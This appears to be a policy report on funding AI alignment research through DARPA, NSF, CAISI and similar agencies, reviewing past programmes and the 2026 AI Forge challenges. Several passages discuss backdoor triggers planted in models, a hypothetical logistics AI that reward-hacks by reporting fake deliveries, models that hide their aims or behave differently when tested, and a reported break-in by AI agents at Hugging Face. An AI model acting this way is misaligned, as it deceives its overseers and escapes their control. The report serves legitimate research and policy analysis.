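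Others reply that fields usually grow through money and secure jobs. Alignment has fewer researchers than linguistics, so it seems unlikely to be too big already. Machine learning is very large and still makes progress, and its main conferences reject about three quarters of the papers they receive. By some accounts, private funders also choose mostly on superficial signs, so they may not be much better judges than a public agency. France gives unusually many mathematicians permanent public posts, and its mathematicians had won 13 of the first 66 Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics. The United States, a far larger country, had won 15.

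The French example is weaker evidence than it seems, because mathematicians can check a proof. Benchmarks and customers provide a similar check in machine learning. But the critics' argument doesn't justify a budget of zero. A little bad research does hardly any harm as long as good researchers can still find one another, and several areas in the expert survey, such as tests of hacking ability, produce results that outsiders can check. The danger grows with the speed of expansion and the share of money spent on work nobody can evaluate.

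An agency could therefore tie its growth to the number of people it trusts to choose projects. If each person could grant $47 million a year, as at Coefficient Giving, an agency that hired ten a year would be spending over $2 billion a year by its fifth. It would have hired 50 such people, about as many as the whole field has now.

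## How does DARPA run research, and how well does it work?

For years DARPA has reported a staff of about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 programme managers, who choose what to fund. According to DARPA, Congress gave the agency $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. If the staff is still that size, each manager handles about $43 million a year, close to the $47 million that each grantmaker at Coefficient Giving handled.

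A DARPA manager thinks up a programme, picks the teams, visits them, changes their targets and stops paying those that fall behind. This is known as the ARPA model, after the agency's original name. The Eisenhower administration founded the agency in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its managers come from universities, companies and the armed forces, usually for three to five years, and their badges show the date they have to leave.

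### One programme from idea to end

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, joined DARPA in 2011. Researchers in Washington State and California had just shown that they could remotely break into an ordinary car's computers and take over its brakes. Through her programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, Fisher wanted to find out whether programmers could write vehicle software without the errors that hackers exploit, and prove mathematically that they were absent.

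Before DARPA pays for a programme, the programme's manager has to answer a set of questions called the Heilmeier catechism, after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. The table applies these questions to Fisher's programme in hindsight.

| Question | Fisher's programme |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Write vehicle software that hackers can't break into |
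| How do people do it now, and what are the limits? | They test software and repair holes as they find them, but testing misses some |
| What is new, and why should it work? | In 2009 Australian researchers had proved the core of a small operating system correct |
| Who cares? | The armed forces, whose vehicles are full of networked computers |
| What are the risks? | Proofs may take too long for software of a useful size |
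| How much will it cost, and how long will it take? | Four and a half years, in three phases |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | Professional hackers attack the vehicles |

If an idea is too uncertain for a full programme, a manager can first pay for a "seedling", a small study meant to move it, in DARPA's words, from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". A failed seedling costs little. If the seedling goes well, the manager asks the agency's leaders for a full programme and publishes an open call. The call sets out the problem and the targets but lets applicants choose the method. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes a February 2026 call for proposals to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning. Government reviewers judge each proposal against the call, and the manager can then choose teams that will try different approaches.

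Fisher's programme started in 2012. Some teams wrote software for a small drone, others worked on cars or on tools for writing proofs, and a separate team of hackers attacked the results. In 2015 the hackers spent six weeks trying to take over an unmanned military helicopter, with more access to its computers than a real enemy would have had. They failed, though they could have done it easily at the start of the programme. Fisher had left the year before, and two other managers ran the programme until it ended in 2017.

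DARPA expects others to put its inventions to use, but a successful final test doesn't guarantee that they will. Boeing took part in Fisher's programme, and the operating system at its centre was free for anyone to copy. Yet most military software still contains the kind of errors the programme showed how to avoid, and in 2025 DARPA was paying for new projects to persuade the armed services to adopt its methods.

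Meeting DARPA's targets doesn't guarantee more money. In 1971 ARPA paid several competing teams to build computers that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10 per cent. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target in 1976. But it was slow and could handle only a narrow range of sentences, and DARPA ended the programme instead of funding the next stage that researchers had expected. DARPA did not fund speech research on a large scale again until the 1980s.

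### What 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 mean

The Pentagon sorts its research by how close it is to use. Category 6.1 is basic research, which seeks knowledge without requiring a particular application. Category 6.2 is applied research, directed at a known military need. Category 6.3 is advanced technology development, in which engineers build prototypes and test them in realistic conditions. A theory of when AI systems hide their aims would be 6.1, a method for detecting hidden aims in a planning assistant would probably be 6.2, and a trial of that method in a military exercise would be 6.3.

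The category affects who can do the work and who can read about it. Under Pentagon policy, university researchers can normally publish 6.1 work, and usually 6.2 work done on campus, without asking permission. Secrecy and export controls become more likely as a project gets closer to a weapon. Alignment researchers who want every developer to use their methods therefore have good reason to check a DARPA contract's category.

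Most of DARPA's money is for work closer to use. For fiscal 2026 the agency requested $360.5 million for a new basic research line that merges several older ones, according to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*. It requested $1,733.5 million, nearly five times as much, for its main 6.3 line, as listed in HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*. The whole Pentagon spent about $2.7 billion on basic research in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026). (The Department of War is the Defense Department's current name.)

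DARPA has usually run about 250 programmes at a time, at an average of about $17 million a year each. A single alignment programme of ordinary size would therefore cost more than CAISI's funding ceiling. But a programme that took the same average share of GDP as Apollo or the Manhattan Project would cost 11 to 15 times DARPA's entire budget, so DARPA could only host something far smaller.

### How NSF does it

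At the National Science Foundation (NSF), most project ideas come from applicants. A panel of outside scientists rates each proposal's intellectual merit and wider benefits, and an NSF officer considers the ratings when deciding whether to fund it. The scientist then has several years to do the work and can change direction if the results are surprising. NSF rarely stops a grant because of a missed target.

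This system is fair to people without connections in Washington, and it suits questions that can't be answered on a schedule, but panels tend to mark down ideas that some members dislike. Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022) cites studies that found federal funders averse to risk even when told to fund innovative work. It also cites Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, who thinks the power of programme managers is a big part of why the ARPA model works. She is not a neutral source, but some independent evidence from ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's copy of DARPA, supports her view.

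ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores, as NSF does, but lets its programme directors overrule them. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney compared the scores with the directors' choices and found that directors tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. The projects they picked over higher-scoring ones did about as well as the other funded projects on early measures such as papers and patents. It is too early to say whether any of the stranger ideas the directors took on will change the energy industry.

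### The ARPANET and Strategic Computing

DARPA's admirers mention the ARPANET first among its successes. The internet grew from this computer network. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, was tired of needing a separate terminal for each computer his office paid for. By his own account, he got $1 million from the agency's director in about 20 minutes. A small company near Boston won the contract to build the switches, and the network linked four sites by the end of 1969.

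Several of the universities didn't want to share their computers with strangers, but ARPA could insist because it paid for those computers. The agency doesn't have that leverage over frontier AI companies. The ARPANET is also weak evidence of how well DARPA works now, because in the 1960s its computing office gave a few universities large, multiyear grants with loose terms, and Heilmeier's questions came later. Someone else might well have built such a network, since the British physicist Donald Davies independently had the same idea and got a small network running at about the same time.

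DARPA's first very large AI programme went much less well. Between 1983 and 1993 the agency spent an extra $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe in *Strategic Computing* (2002). It had three showpiece projects: a vehicle that would drive itself across country for the Army, a computer assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. All three needed better machine vision, speech recognition and automated reasoning, which in turn needed faster chips and new kinds of computer. The planners drew this up as a pyramid and set dates by which each layer was to deliver what the layer above it needed.

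The layers were late, and those that did arrive often didn't fit together. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. It got faster, but shadows and mud kept causing it to make errors, and DARPA gave up on it at the end of the decade. The people in charge also disagreed about what the programme was for. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted demonstrations to show Congress, while Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted general technology that any later project could use. Both left in 1985. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, thought AI wasn't ready and cut its funding sharply. By the early 1990s the rest of the initiative had mostly turned into a programme for developing faster computers.

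Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved machine intelligence but produced a good deal of useful technology. Speech recognition improved greatly, and a planning tool that grew out of this work helped the Army move supplies to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991. DARPA's own officials estimated that the savings repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI.

Strategic Computing is the past DARPA programme that an ambitious alignment programme would most resemble, because it tried to advance a whole immature field on a schedule. It had money and military customers, but they didn't make up for missing ideas. DARPA's short staff terms bring in new people, but they also meant that none of the programme's designers were still there when it ran into trouble.

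### Where does the ARPA model fit?

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the ARPA model suits research with a definite mission, on a technology near the bottom of its S-curve, in a field where markets and existing funders are failing to connect good ideas with money. The S-curve describes how new technologies often respond to effort, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they reach their limits. If companies are already improving the technology quickly, a temporary program manager has little to add.

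Alignment seems to fit this description fairly well. It has a mission, most of its methods are young, and companies have little reason to pay for parts of it. But the ARPA model depends on a manager who can tell which teams are making progress, and that may be impossible for the hardest alignment problems.

Few studies have tried to measure what the model achieves. Goldstein and three colleagues followed 25 clean-energy start-ups that won ARPA-E money in 2010, the agency's first full year of awards. Their 2020 paper in *Nature Energy* compared these companies with rejected applicants and with similar start-ups that had never applied. The winners patented about twice as often as other clean-energy start-ups. Their business outcomes (survival, investment and successful sale) were better than those of the rejected applicants, but no better than those of the other start-ups.

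Some of the winners' advantage in patents probably comes from ARPA-E having picked good companies, and the sample of 25 is small. With those caveats, the result looks like that of Fisher's programme on a larger scale, in that the money helped people invent things but did much less to get the inventions used.

An Air Force programme provides a cleaner test of the open call, one part of the model. For decades the Air Force had told small companies what to develop. From 2018 it also ran competitions in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jessica Wong (2021) compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost, which should have been almost equally good.

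Narrowly winning an open competition raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital by about 5 percentage points, and its chance of getting a further military contract outside the small-business scheme by about 7 points. Winning a conventional competition raised neither chance, and mainly helped the company win more awards of the same kind. Larger awards don't explain the difference, because the open awards were smaller.

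DARPA's programme calls fall between the two, since the manager sets the goal and applicants choose the method. Its offices also keep general calls open for ideas outside any current programme. DARPA says one of these excludes work that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements". The Air Force result gives some support to general calls, at least for companies with something to sell.

### Why nobody can grade DARPA itself

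No comparable study exists for DARPA as a whole. The agency doesn't rank applicants in a way that would let economists compare those who barely won funding with those who barely missed it, and some of its work is secret. Its reputation also rests on a few enormous successes. If one programme in 50 were a great success and the rest achieved little, an evaluator who studied 20 at random would have a 67 per cent chance of finding no great success, and would then probably recommend closing the agency.

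The passage of time makes DARPA's results harder to judge. In 1990 its self-driving vehicle of the 1980s looked like a waste of money. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for driving a robot car across the Mojave Desert, and no entrant got further than about seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished the course, and people from those teams went on to start much of the self-driving car industry. The 1980s vehicle may have contributed to this or made hardly any difference, and it is difficult to see how anyone could tell which.

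In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how often the armed forces or industry take up DARPA's inventions. It looked at 150 programmes that DARPA had completed over five years, but couldn't calculate a reliable rate because the agency defined and recorded success inconsistently. Because DARPA tolerates failure, it needs better records so that people can tell whether a programme failed because it was ambitious or because it was badly run.

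### The case for DARPA

Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio, has made the fullest public case for funding alignment through defence. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*, he called for a Manhattan Project that would pursue many unconventional approaches to alignment at once. His colleagues had found members of Congress open to a public and private effort on that scale, according to *Making a conservative case for alignment*. In February 2025, in AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, he specifically recommended DARPA-style programmes.

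Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) argued in the Wall Street Journal (*Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*) that the Pentagon was buying powerful AI without a comparable investment in making it steerable. They cite research showing that a model can have a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger activates, and they fear that an enemy could plant one. They want the government to fund neglected alignment research directly, as it once did with cryptography. They would also require companies that win large defence AI contracts to devote part of their computing power to work such as interpretability and reliable shutdown, and would attach similar conditions to AI data centres on federal land.

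The contract condition could raise a substantial sum. Rosenblatt and Berg say each contract is worth up to $200 million. If four companies had contracts for the full amount and had to spend 5 per cent on alignment, the total would be $40 million, four times CAISI's limit. The Pentagon, like any regulator, would have difficulty telling alignment research from ordinary product work.

Rosenblatt's company, AE Studio, would be among the first to apply for the money if Congress took his advice. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it does give him an interest in the outcome. AE Studio does alignment research and offers it to the government. According to its *We do alignment work on neglected approaches*, it has qualified for three marketplaces through which defence and intelligence agencies buy research, including one run by DARPA. DARPA has also paid it to run a small exploratory project,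 or "seedling", on alignment. The AI Alignment Foundation, a non-profit that AE Studio founded, says it engages actively with DARPA too.

### Does the military need aligned AI?

An army can't use a weapon that ignores orders. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. In a 2026 report, the Washington think tank CNAS says it expects trust to become the main limit on what the military can do with AI. It distinguishes three dangers: a system may be unreliable, an enemy may have tampered with it, or it may pursue goals that nobody gave it. Many of the same tools help against tampering and misalignment, but misalignment can arise in training without any enemy and may get worse as systems become more capable.

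So the military does have a stake in the hard part of the problem, but it is less certain that it will act on it. An officer buying an AI system this year will notice if it confuses two countries, and will insist on a fix. But she is no more likely than a commercial customer to notice if it hides its aims. A commander who fears that a rival will deploy first may also accept a system she doesn't fully trust. And she needs a system that obeys her, which is a narrower requirement than being honest with the public or refusing an unlawful order.

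Rosenblatt also argues that alignment makes AI more capable, so whoever invests in it wins the race. AE Studio lists ten recent papers in support. At least three are mainly about getting more math or logic problems right. Another is about reducing the ability a model loses when it learns from human ratings, which implies that this training can make a model less capable. The papers are evidence that some techniques with roots in alignment improve products, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would stay obedient in a war.

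The argument for DARPA is that it can fund research companies neglect because it isn't profitable, such as work on a reliable way to find hidden triggers. The ten papers therefore provide little support for that argument.

### Would defence money last?

Supporters of a defence agency can also point out that both parties vote for defence, and the administration's 2027 budget supports their case. It would cut NIST's funding by more than half and raise DARPA's by 17 per cent. Pentagon research and development as a whole would rise from $144.9 billion to $210.4 billion, according to GovCIO's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*. The budget would also abolish a NIST programme that helps small manufacturers, although the administration's nominee to run the institute had told senators in March that he supported the programme (Government Executive, 2026).

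But a stable total doesn't protect any one subject. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct military purpose, and ARPA later transferred its university materials laboratories to NSF. Speech recognition lost its funding in 1976 after the program met its target. Schwartz cut AI funding in the late 1980s under the same president who had started Strategic Computing. A new office director at DARPA can damage a line of research as much as a new government can elsewhere, and directors change more often than governments do.

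A three- to five-year term matters a good deal for alignment because it is long enough to start a field of research but too short to finish one. DARPA's defenders would answer that other funders should take over what works, but that depends on those funders, which in alignment are mostly small.

### Can DARPA back neglected ideas?

This is probably the strongest argument for DARPA. One manager with $17 million a year could fund work on AI control or model organisms, which the main conferences have mostly ignored, without having to persuade a panel of interpretability researchers. Evidence from ARPA-E suggests that managers do use this freedom. AE Studio likewise recommends many attempts, each with a small chance of success. It provides researchers with engineers and computing power so they can quickly find out which ideas are good.

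The last of Heilmeier's questions is the hard one for alignment research. Fisher could hire hackers and see whether they got into the helicopter. A manager who wants to know whether a model hides its aims has no exam that good. She could have one team plant flaws in models and another look for them, which would be a very good use of DARPA's methods. For the deeper theoretical questions, a team might pass any exam she set without solving the problem people cared about, as was possible with Harpy's target.

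The lack of peer review is also a risk in a field where results are hard to check, because a mistaken manager may fund four years of bad research with no one in a position to stop her. DARPA would need to recruit managers who know alignment well, but the field has few such people, and some wouldn't work for a defence agency. The safety researcher Alex Turner, for example, resigned from Google DeepMind after raising concerns about its defence agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*.

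### Other possible homes

| Host | What it would bring | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Quick decisions, unusual ideas, clear tests | Short programmes, military purpose |
| NSF | Universities, open publication, patience | Slow and cautious panels |
| Energy Department laboratories | Supercomputers, security, permanent staff | Other priorities, hard to drop weak teams |
| CAISI | Contact with companies, expertise in testing | Tiny budget, no permanent head |
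| New agency | A single purpose | Years to set up, no established support |

NSF is well suited to funding theory. A mathematician studying how learning systems generalise may need six years and can't say in advance what she will find, so a DARPA manager would have trouble writing milestones for her. NSF grants also help train students. Its review panels would probably favour subjects that are already popular, unless Congress or NSF set money aside for others.

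The Department of Energy, which Hammond named as a possible host for his project, has 17 national laboratories. Three of them look after the country's nuclear weapons, and since 1992 they have had to judge without test explosions whether the weapons still work. They use simulations and component tests, and the two laboratories that design warheads check each other's conclusions. This is the government's closest experience to certifying a dangerous machine that it can't fully test. The comparison is limited, because physicists know far more about what happens inside a warhead than anyone knows about what happens inside a large AI model. The laboratories' supercomputers are also in demand for the Genesis Mission, which has a much more powerful sponsor than Hammond's project.

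CAISI would be well placed to set the exams because it already tests companies' models, but it can't run a large grant programme with $10 million and a cap on the experts it may hire. A similar office in Britain, the UK AI Security Institute, runs one with more support. Its Alignment Project has chosen 60 projects and has £27 million in total, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages at most £450,000 per project, much less than a typical DARPA contract, so the programme can try many ideas but can't pay for large experiments.

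A new agency could avoid both the military purpose and the existing bureaucracy. The obvious precedent is Britain's ARIA, which works outside defence. Its Safeguarded AI programme funds work in fields far from ordinary machine learning, such as category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in 2026.

The American precedents are less encouraging about speed. Congress authorised ARPA-E in 2007 but did not fund it until 2009. President Biden proposed a similar agency for health, ARPA-H, in the spring of 2021. It was meant to copy DARPA's culture, including limited terms for the director and freedom to stop projects immediately, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*. ARPA-H's first director took office in October 2022, and the Trump administration dismissed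 her in February 2025. If powerful AI is only a few years away, an agency that needs two years to start work would miss much of the time in which its research could help.

No single agency suits all alignment research, so Congress could divide the work. NSF could pay for theory and training, DARPA for problems with a clear test, and CAISI could design the tests and arrange access to models. The three are already working together on AI Forge, along with universities and frontier AI companies, according to DARPA (2026). A joint programme can start much sooner than a new agency. But each of the three might assume that another is paying for the difficult part, so Congress would need to make one of them responsible for the result.

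## What have DARPA and similar agencies done for AI safety so far?

DARPA has invested more than $2 billion in AI for national security since 2018 through its AI Next campaign, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. The campaign covered almost every kind of AI. Only a few of its programmes were about safety, and those dealt mostly with ordinary reliability.

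Suppose an army uses AI to plan its deliveries. If the system misreads a map and sends trucks to the wrong town, it is unreliable, and better maps may fix it. Better maps won't help if the system reads them correctly but has learned to report fake deliveries because its training rewarded high delivery figures. In that case it is misaligned. Research on reliability can help with alignment because both problems call for good tests, but it could also make the army's systems very accurate without making them honest.

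| Programme | Main funder | Subject | Alignment or reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | DARPA | Showing people why a system gave an answer | Mostly reliability |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Certifying vehicles that use machine learning | Reliability |
| GARD | DARPA | Resisting deceptive inputs | Reliability |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Finding hidden triggers | Both |
| In the Moment | DARPA | Matching a trusted person's priorities | Alignment, narrowly |
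| AI Quantified | DARPA | Predicting what a system can do | Reliability |
| SABER | DARPA | Attacking military AI to find its weaknesses | Reliability |
| CLARA | DARPA | Combining machine learning with logical proof | Reliability |
| AICRAFT | DARPA | Giving alignment researchers engineers | Alignment |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | Interpretability, control and robustness | Both |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | Safety of systems that learn | Mostly reliability |
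| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | Alignment and control | Alignment |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Checking the work of AI that nobody trusts | Mostly control |

### Explanations that people like

DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Neural networks had recently become much better than older programs at tasks such as recognising images, but even their designers often couldn't say why a network had given a particular answer. DARPA paid about a dozen teams to build systems that could explain their answers without becoming less accurate. Oregon State University received $6.5 million. Many teams worked on heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. A heat map might show that a network had recognised a boat mainly from the water around it.

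The teams tested their explanations on more than 12,000 people. *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), a retrospective by the programme's first manager, David Gunning, and three colleagues, reports that people preferred systems that provided explanations. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. But they took effort to understand, which sometimes made people do worse at the task, and no single kind suited everyone.

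People may also like an explanation that is false. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the values inside a trained network with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and found that some popular heat maps hardly changed. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture, so they could not have shown the network's reasons.

Changing part of a network and watching what happens gives better evidence. With money from Explainable AI, David Bau and his colleagues at MIT found units in an image-generating network that corresponded to trees. When they switched those units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. Bau now leads a $9 million NSF-funded project that lets academics study the insides of large language models.

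Research into what causes a model's behaviour is useful for alignment because it can help people look for hidden aims. DARPA deserves some credit for supporting this research early through its Explainable AI programme. But the interpretability teams at frontier AI companies grew mainly out of those companies' own research, and would probably exist without the programme.

### Aircraft, stop signs and hidden triggers

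DARPA started its Assured Autonomy programme in 2018 to help engineers certify vehicles and aircraft that use machine learning. Boeing supplied an experimental system that used a camera and a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centre line. Researchers at Berkeley ran the system in a flight simulator and used software to search for conditions in which it failed. In some, the aircraft left the runway entirely. The researchers worked out the causes, retrained the network and eliminated several of the failures.

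The method worked because the engineers could state the goal exactly, which was to keep the aircraft close to a line. The search software could then count every time the aircraft strayed from the line as a failure. Nobody can write a similarly exact rule for whether an AI agent is managing a business honestly.

GARD, which ended in 2024, dealt with deceptive inputs. Researchers had shown that a few stickers on a stop sign could make a network read it as a speed limit sign. IBM received $3.6 million to extend a free software library that lets developers attack their own models and try out defences. In 2024 DARPA began handing GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, so the military did take over this safety programme's results. The defences are less dependable than the tools for testing them. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues broke 13 published defences, mostly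 by adapting their attacks to each one.

Rosenblatt and Berg fear that an enemy could plant a hidden trigger in a model. The same concern had already led IARPA, which funds high-risk research for the American intelligence agencies, to start a programme called TrojAI in 2019. NIST trained large numbers of networks and put triggers in about half of them. For example, a network might read stop signs correctly unless there was a yellow sticker on them. Research teams then had to work out which networks had triggers. NIST kept some networks secret so that nobody could tune a method to the answers.

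The teams did well in several rounds with small networks. Large language models are harder, because almost any phrase could be the trigger and training thousands of example models is too expensive. Searching a model for hidden aims would be difficult for the same two reasons, and the model might also work against the search.

### A medic's priorities

In the Moment, a program DARPA announced in 2022, uses the word alignment in a narrow sense, to mean how closely an AI system's choices match those of a person whom others trust. DARPA wanted to measure this for decisions with no clear right answer, such as whom to treat first after an explosion, where two experienced medics may disagree. It expected people to be more willing to delegate decisions to a system that shares their priorities.

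In 2024, researchers at the software company Kitware and elsewhere published 62 triage scenarios from this work. They used the scenarios to steer language models towards particular values, such as fairness, or treating people according to what they morally deserve. Their results show that a model's stated choices can be adjusted to fit a person, but not that the model would choose the same way in a real decision, which is the part of alignment that worries Hubinger.

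### DARPA's smaller current programmes

AI Quantified aims to find mathematics that would let engineers predict, with guarantees, which problems an AI system can solve. Engineers now mostly give a system test questions and hope its score carries over to real work. If the programme succeeds, it would supply part of the science of generalisation that Hubinger says is missing. But a system may be able to do something and still not do it, so a guarantee about its abilities would not be enough to predict its behaviour.

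SABER is training a team of specialists to find weaknesses in the AI in military ground vehicles and drones before an enemy does. The team learns to attack these systems, for example by tampering with training data or placing misleading patterns where a camera will see them. This work would be useful even if every system were perfectly aligned, but it would not reveal much about whether a system is misaligned.

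Teams in CLARA, the 2026 programme on machine learning and logical reasoning, are supposed to build both kinds of AI together out of small components, so that people can follow the reasoning and check it. Developers usually attach a reasoning program to a language model or something similar instead, and Daigle reports that DARPA officials think this gives only weak assurance. CLARA's approach would suit a system that plans deliveries under fixed rules. But proving that a plan obeys the rules doesn't help if the rules leave out something people care about.

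AICRAFT, an exploratory project that DARPA awarded to AE Studio, is tiny but addresses alignment itself. It pairs alignment researchers with professional engineers to see whether ideas get tested faster. If they do, the field could put more money to good use, because good engineers are far easier to hire than senior alignment researchers. No results are public so far. The method favours ideas that a quick experiment can settle, which may exclude some of the hardest ones.

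### How AI Forge began

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which is mostly about helping American companies build and sell AI faster. It also notes that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI difficult to use where lives are at stake. The plan recommends that DARPA lead a programme, with CAISI and NSF, to advance interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, but it provides no funding for this.

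DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 at which eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of problems. On 1 June, DARPA published the list as 15 "critical AI challenges" and announced AI Forge, which pays universities to work on them.

In DARPA's announcement, programme manager Matthew Marge explained that companies have the largest models and the most computing power, while universities do deeper research and train students, and some risky projects need both. DARPA hopes that companies will invest in these subjects themselves once the universities have shown what is possible. AI Forge is therefore an attempt to produce the crowding in that Moretti and colleagues found in defence research.

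The programme has purposes besides safety. Erwin Gianchandani, the official responsible at NSF, expects it to "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. DARPA hypothesises that the research will help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. An alignment researcher might still want the money, but a project could count as a success if it made AI more useful without making it more trustworthy.

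### The 15 challenges

The list has five challenges on each of its three subjects. Under interpretability, DARPA wants researchers to find which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, as Bau did with the trees. It also wants them to trace failures that appear only after many steps, and to follow an agent's goals and plans. Finally, it wants explanations to be generated automatically for text, images and sound, without becoming "fluent but unfaithful". Adebayo's experiment had shown the same danger in heat maps eight years earlier.

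The fifth interpretability challenge is about AI systems that do science better than the people who have to judge their work. Many scientific results cannot be tested quickly, so DARPA asks for ways to combine uncertain judgements from people and other AI systems, and to check whether those judges are reliable.

DARPA defines control as making AI systems reliably carry out human intent, which most researchers would call alignment. Its five control challenges have the following aims:

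- models that people can steer, and that ask for help when they are unsure;
- a full record of where each part of an AI system came from;
- containment of agents that may not be trustworthy;
- fast correction of an agent that strays from its task;
- tests whose results predict how an agent will behave in real use.

DARPA justifies this work with concerns taken directly from alignment research: a reward may fail to capture what people wanted, a model may learn a goal that works in training but goes badly wrong in a new situation, and a capable agent may recognise a test and behave differently. DARPA also wants estimates of the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, which testers could otherwise rule out only with millions of trials. It had already listed containment about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

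In the robustness challenges, researchers are to protect models from tampered training data, from attackers who learn as they go, and from an enemy who has taken over some agents in a group. They are also to develop measures of robustness that officials could rely on when certifying a system.

One robustness challenge is to secure models that keep learning while in use. DARPA argues that the benefits of such models outweigh the risks, because an army can't wait for retraining when conditions change. But a model that changes every day could also lose whatever alignment it had when it was last tested. Making continual learning safe from enemies could therefore bring systems into use that are harder to align.

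About half of the 15 challenges bear directly on alignment, by a generous count. The rest would be worth working on even if every American model were perfectly aligned, because adversaries would still attack those models.

### Who can apply to AI Forge

In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information, asked American universities what they could contribute. Marge told them to expect projects lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million, or more. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

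Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition. According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, teams first submit a five-page summary. A governing council invites some of them to present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners, who have 12 months before they demonstrate their results to the council. In the first cycle, a project's budget could not exceed $1.5 million including overheads, half the upper figure Marge had mentioned. If a university charges overheads at 55 per cent of direct costs, about $970,000 is left for the research itself, enough for a small team but not for a laboratory.

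Researchers also get computing power, with no fixed limit, as cloud services or credits for using models. This could help academics a great deal, since few can afford large experiments. But credits normally buy only a model's answers, so interpretability teams may still need a company's permission to examine the model's internals.

Each university may submit one idea per cycle, which its administration must endorse. Carnegie Mellon, with its large AI faculty, gets the same single entry as a small college. If a university submits several, only the first that meets the rules counts. This limit spreads opportunities widely and spares the council from reading hundreds of summaries. But it means university officials make the first and harshest selection, even though the ARPA model is supposed to protect unusual ideas from this kind of committee. These officials may know little about alignment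 and have good reason to prefer a professor with a long record of winning grants.

A project's leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents. Foreign researchers can join a team in other roles, but they need approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories can't take part. These rules are normal for defence research, but they are a drawback in such a small field, where many researchers work in Britain or come from other countries.

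The rules on publication suit alignment much better. DARPA treats the work as fundamental research and expects teams to release their results under a licence that lets anyone, including companies, use and alter them, so a good method from AI Forge could reach every developer. The programme is still closely tied to defence and intelligence, though. Of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists, only NSF and CAISI are outside those fields.

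### What AI Forge costs, and what it has done

In an October 2026 press release about working with NSF, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, the Pentagon listed $40 million for AI Forge but didn't explain how many years this covers or how the agencies will divide it. It promised five times as much, $200 million, for a network of "programmable" laboratories.

At the first cycle's limit of $1.5 million, $40 million would pay for 26 one-year projects if none of it went to computing or administration. GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions in August. If each applied once, about one in five could win a project. The $40 million is four times CAISI's annual ceiling and about 2 per cent of what DARPA has invested through AI Next.

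AI Forge has moved quickly for a government programme, closing its first cycle by late August, less than three months after the announcement. But the forum had no active projects then, and DARPA does not appear to have named any winners by late November. At that time, the programme's website still listed 23 October as the date when the next schedule would be published.

DARPA has changed its list of problems, which it plans to revise every six months. The new version has nine challenges instead of 15, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. It adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which covers how people can justify continuing to trust a system as conditions change. The challenge of judging scientific work by superior AI has moved from interpretability to AI assurance.

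Control now includes AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. In June DARPA had mentioned containing rogue AI scientists only as one use for containment. This is probably the change most relevant to alignment, because Leike's plan depends on being able to trust an automated researcher.

Groups of agents had their own challenge in June but no longer appear in any of the headings. They may come under a broader heading, such as protecting a mission against adaptive adversaries. Neglecting them would be odd after the attack on Hugging Face.

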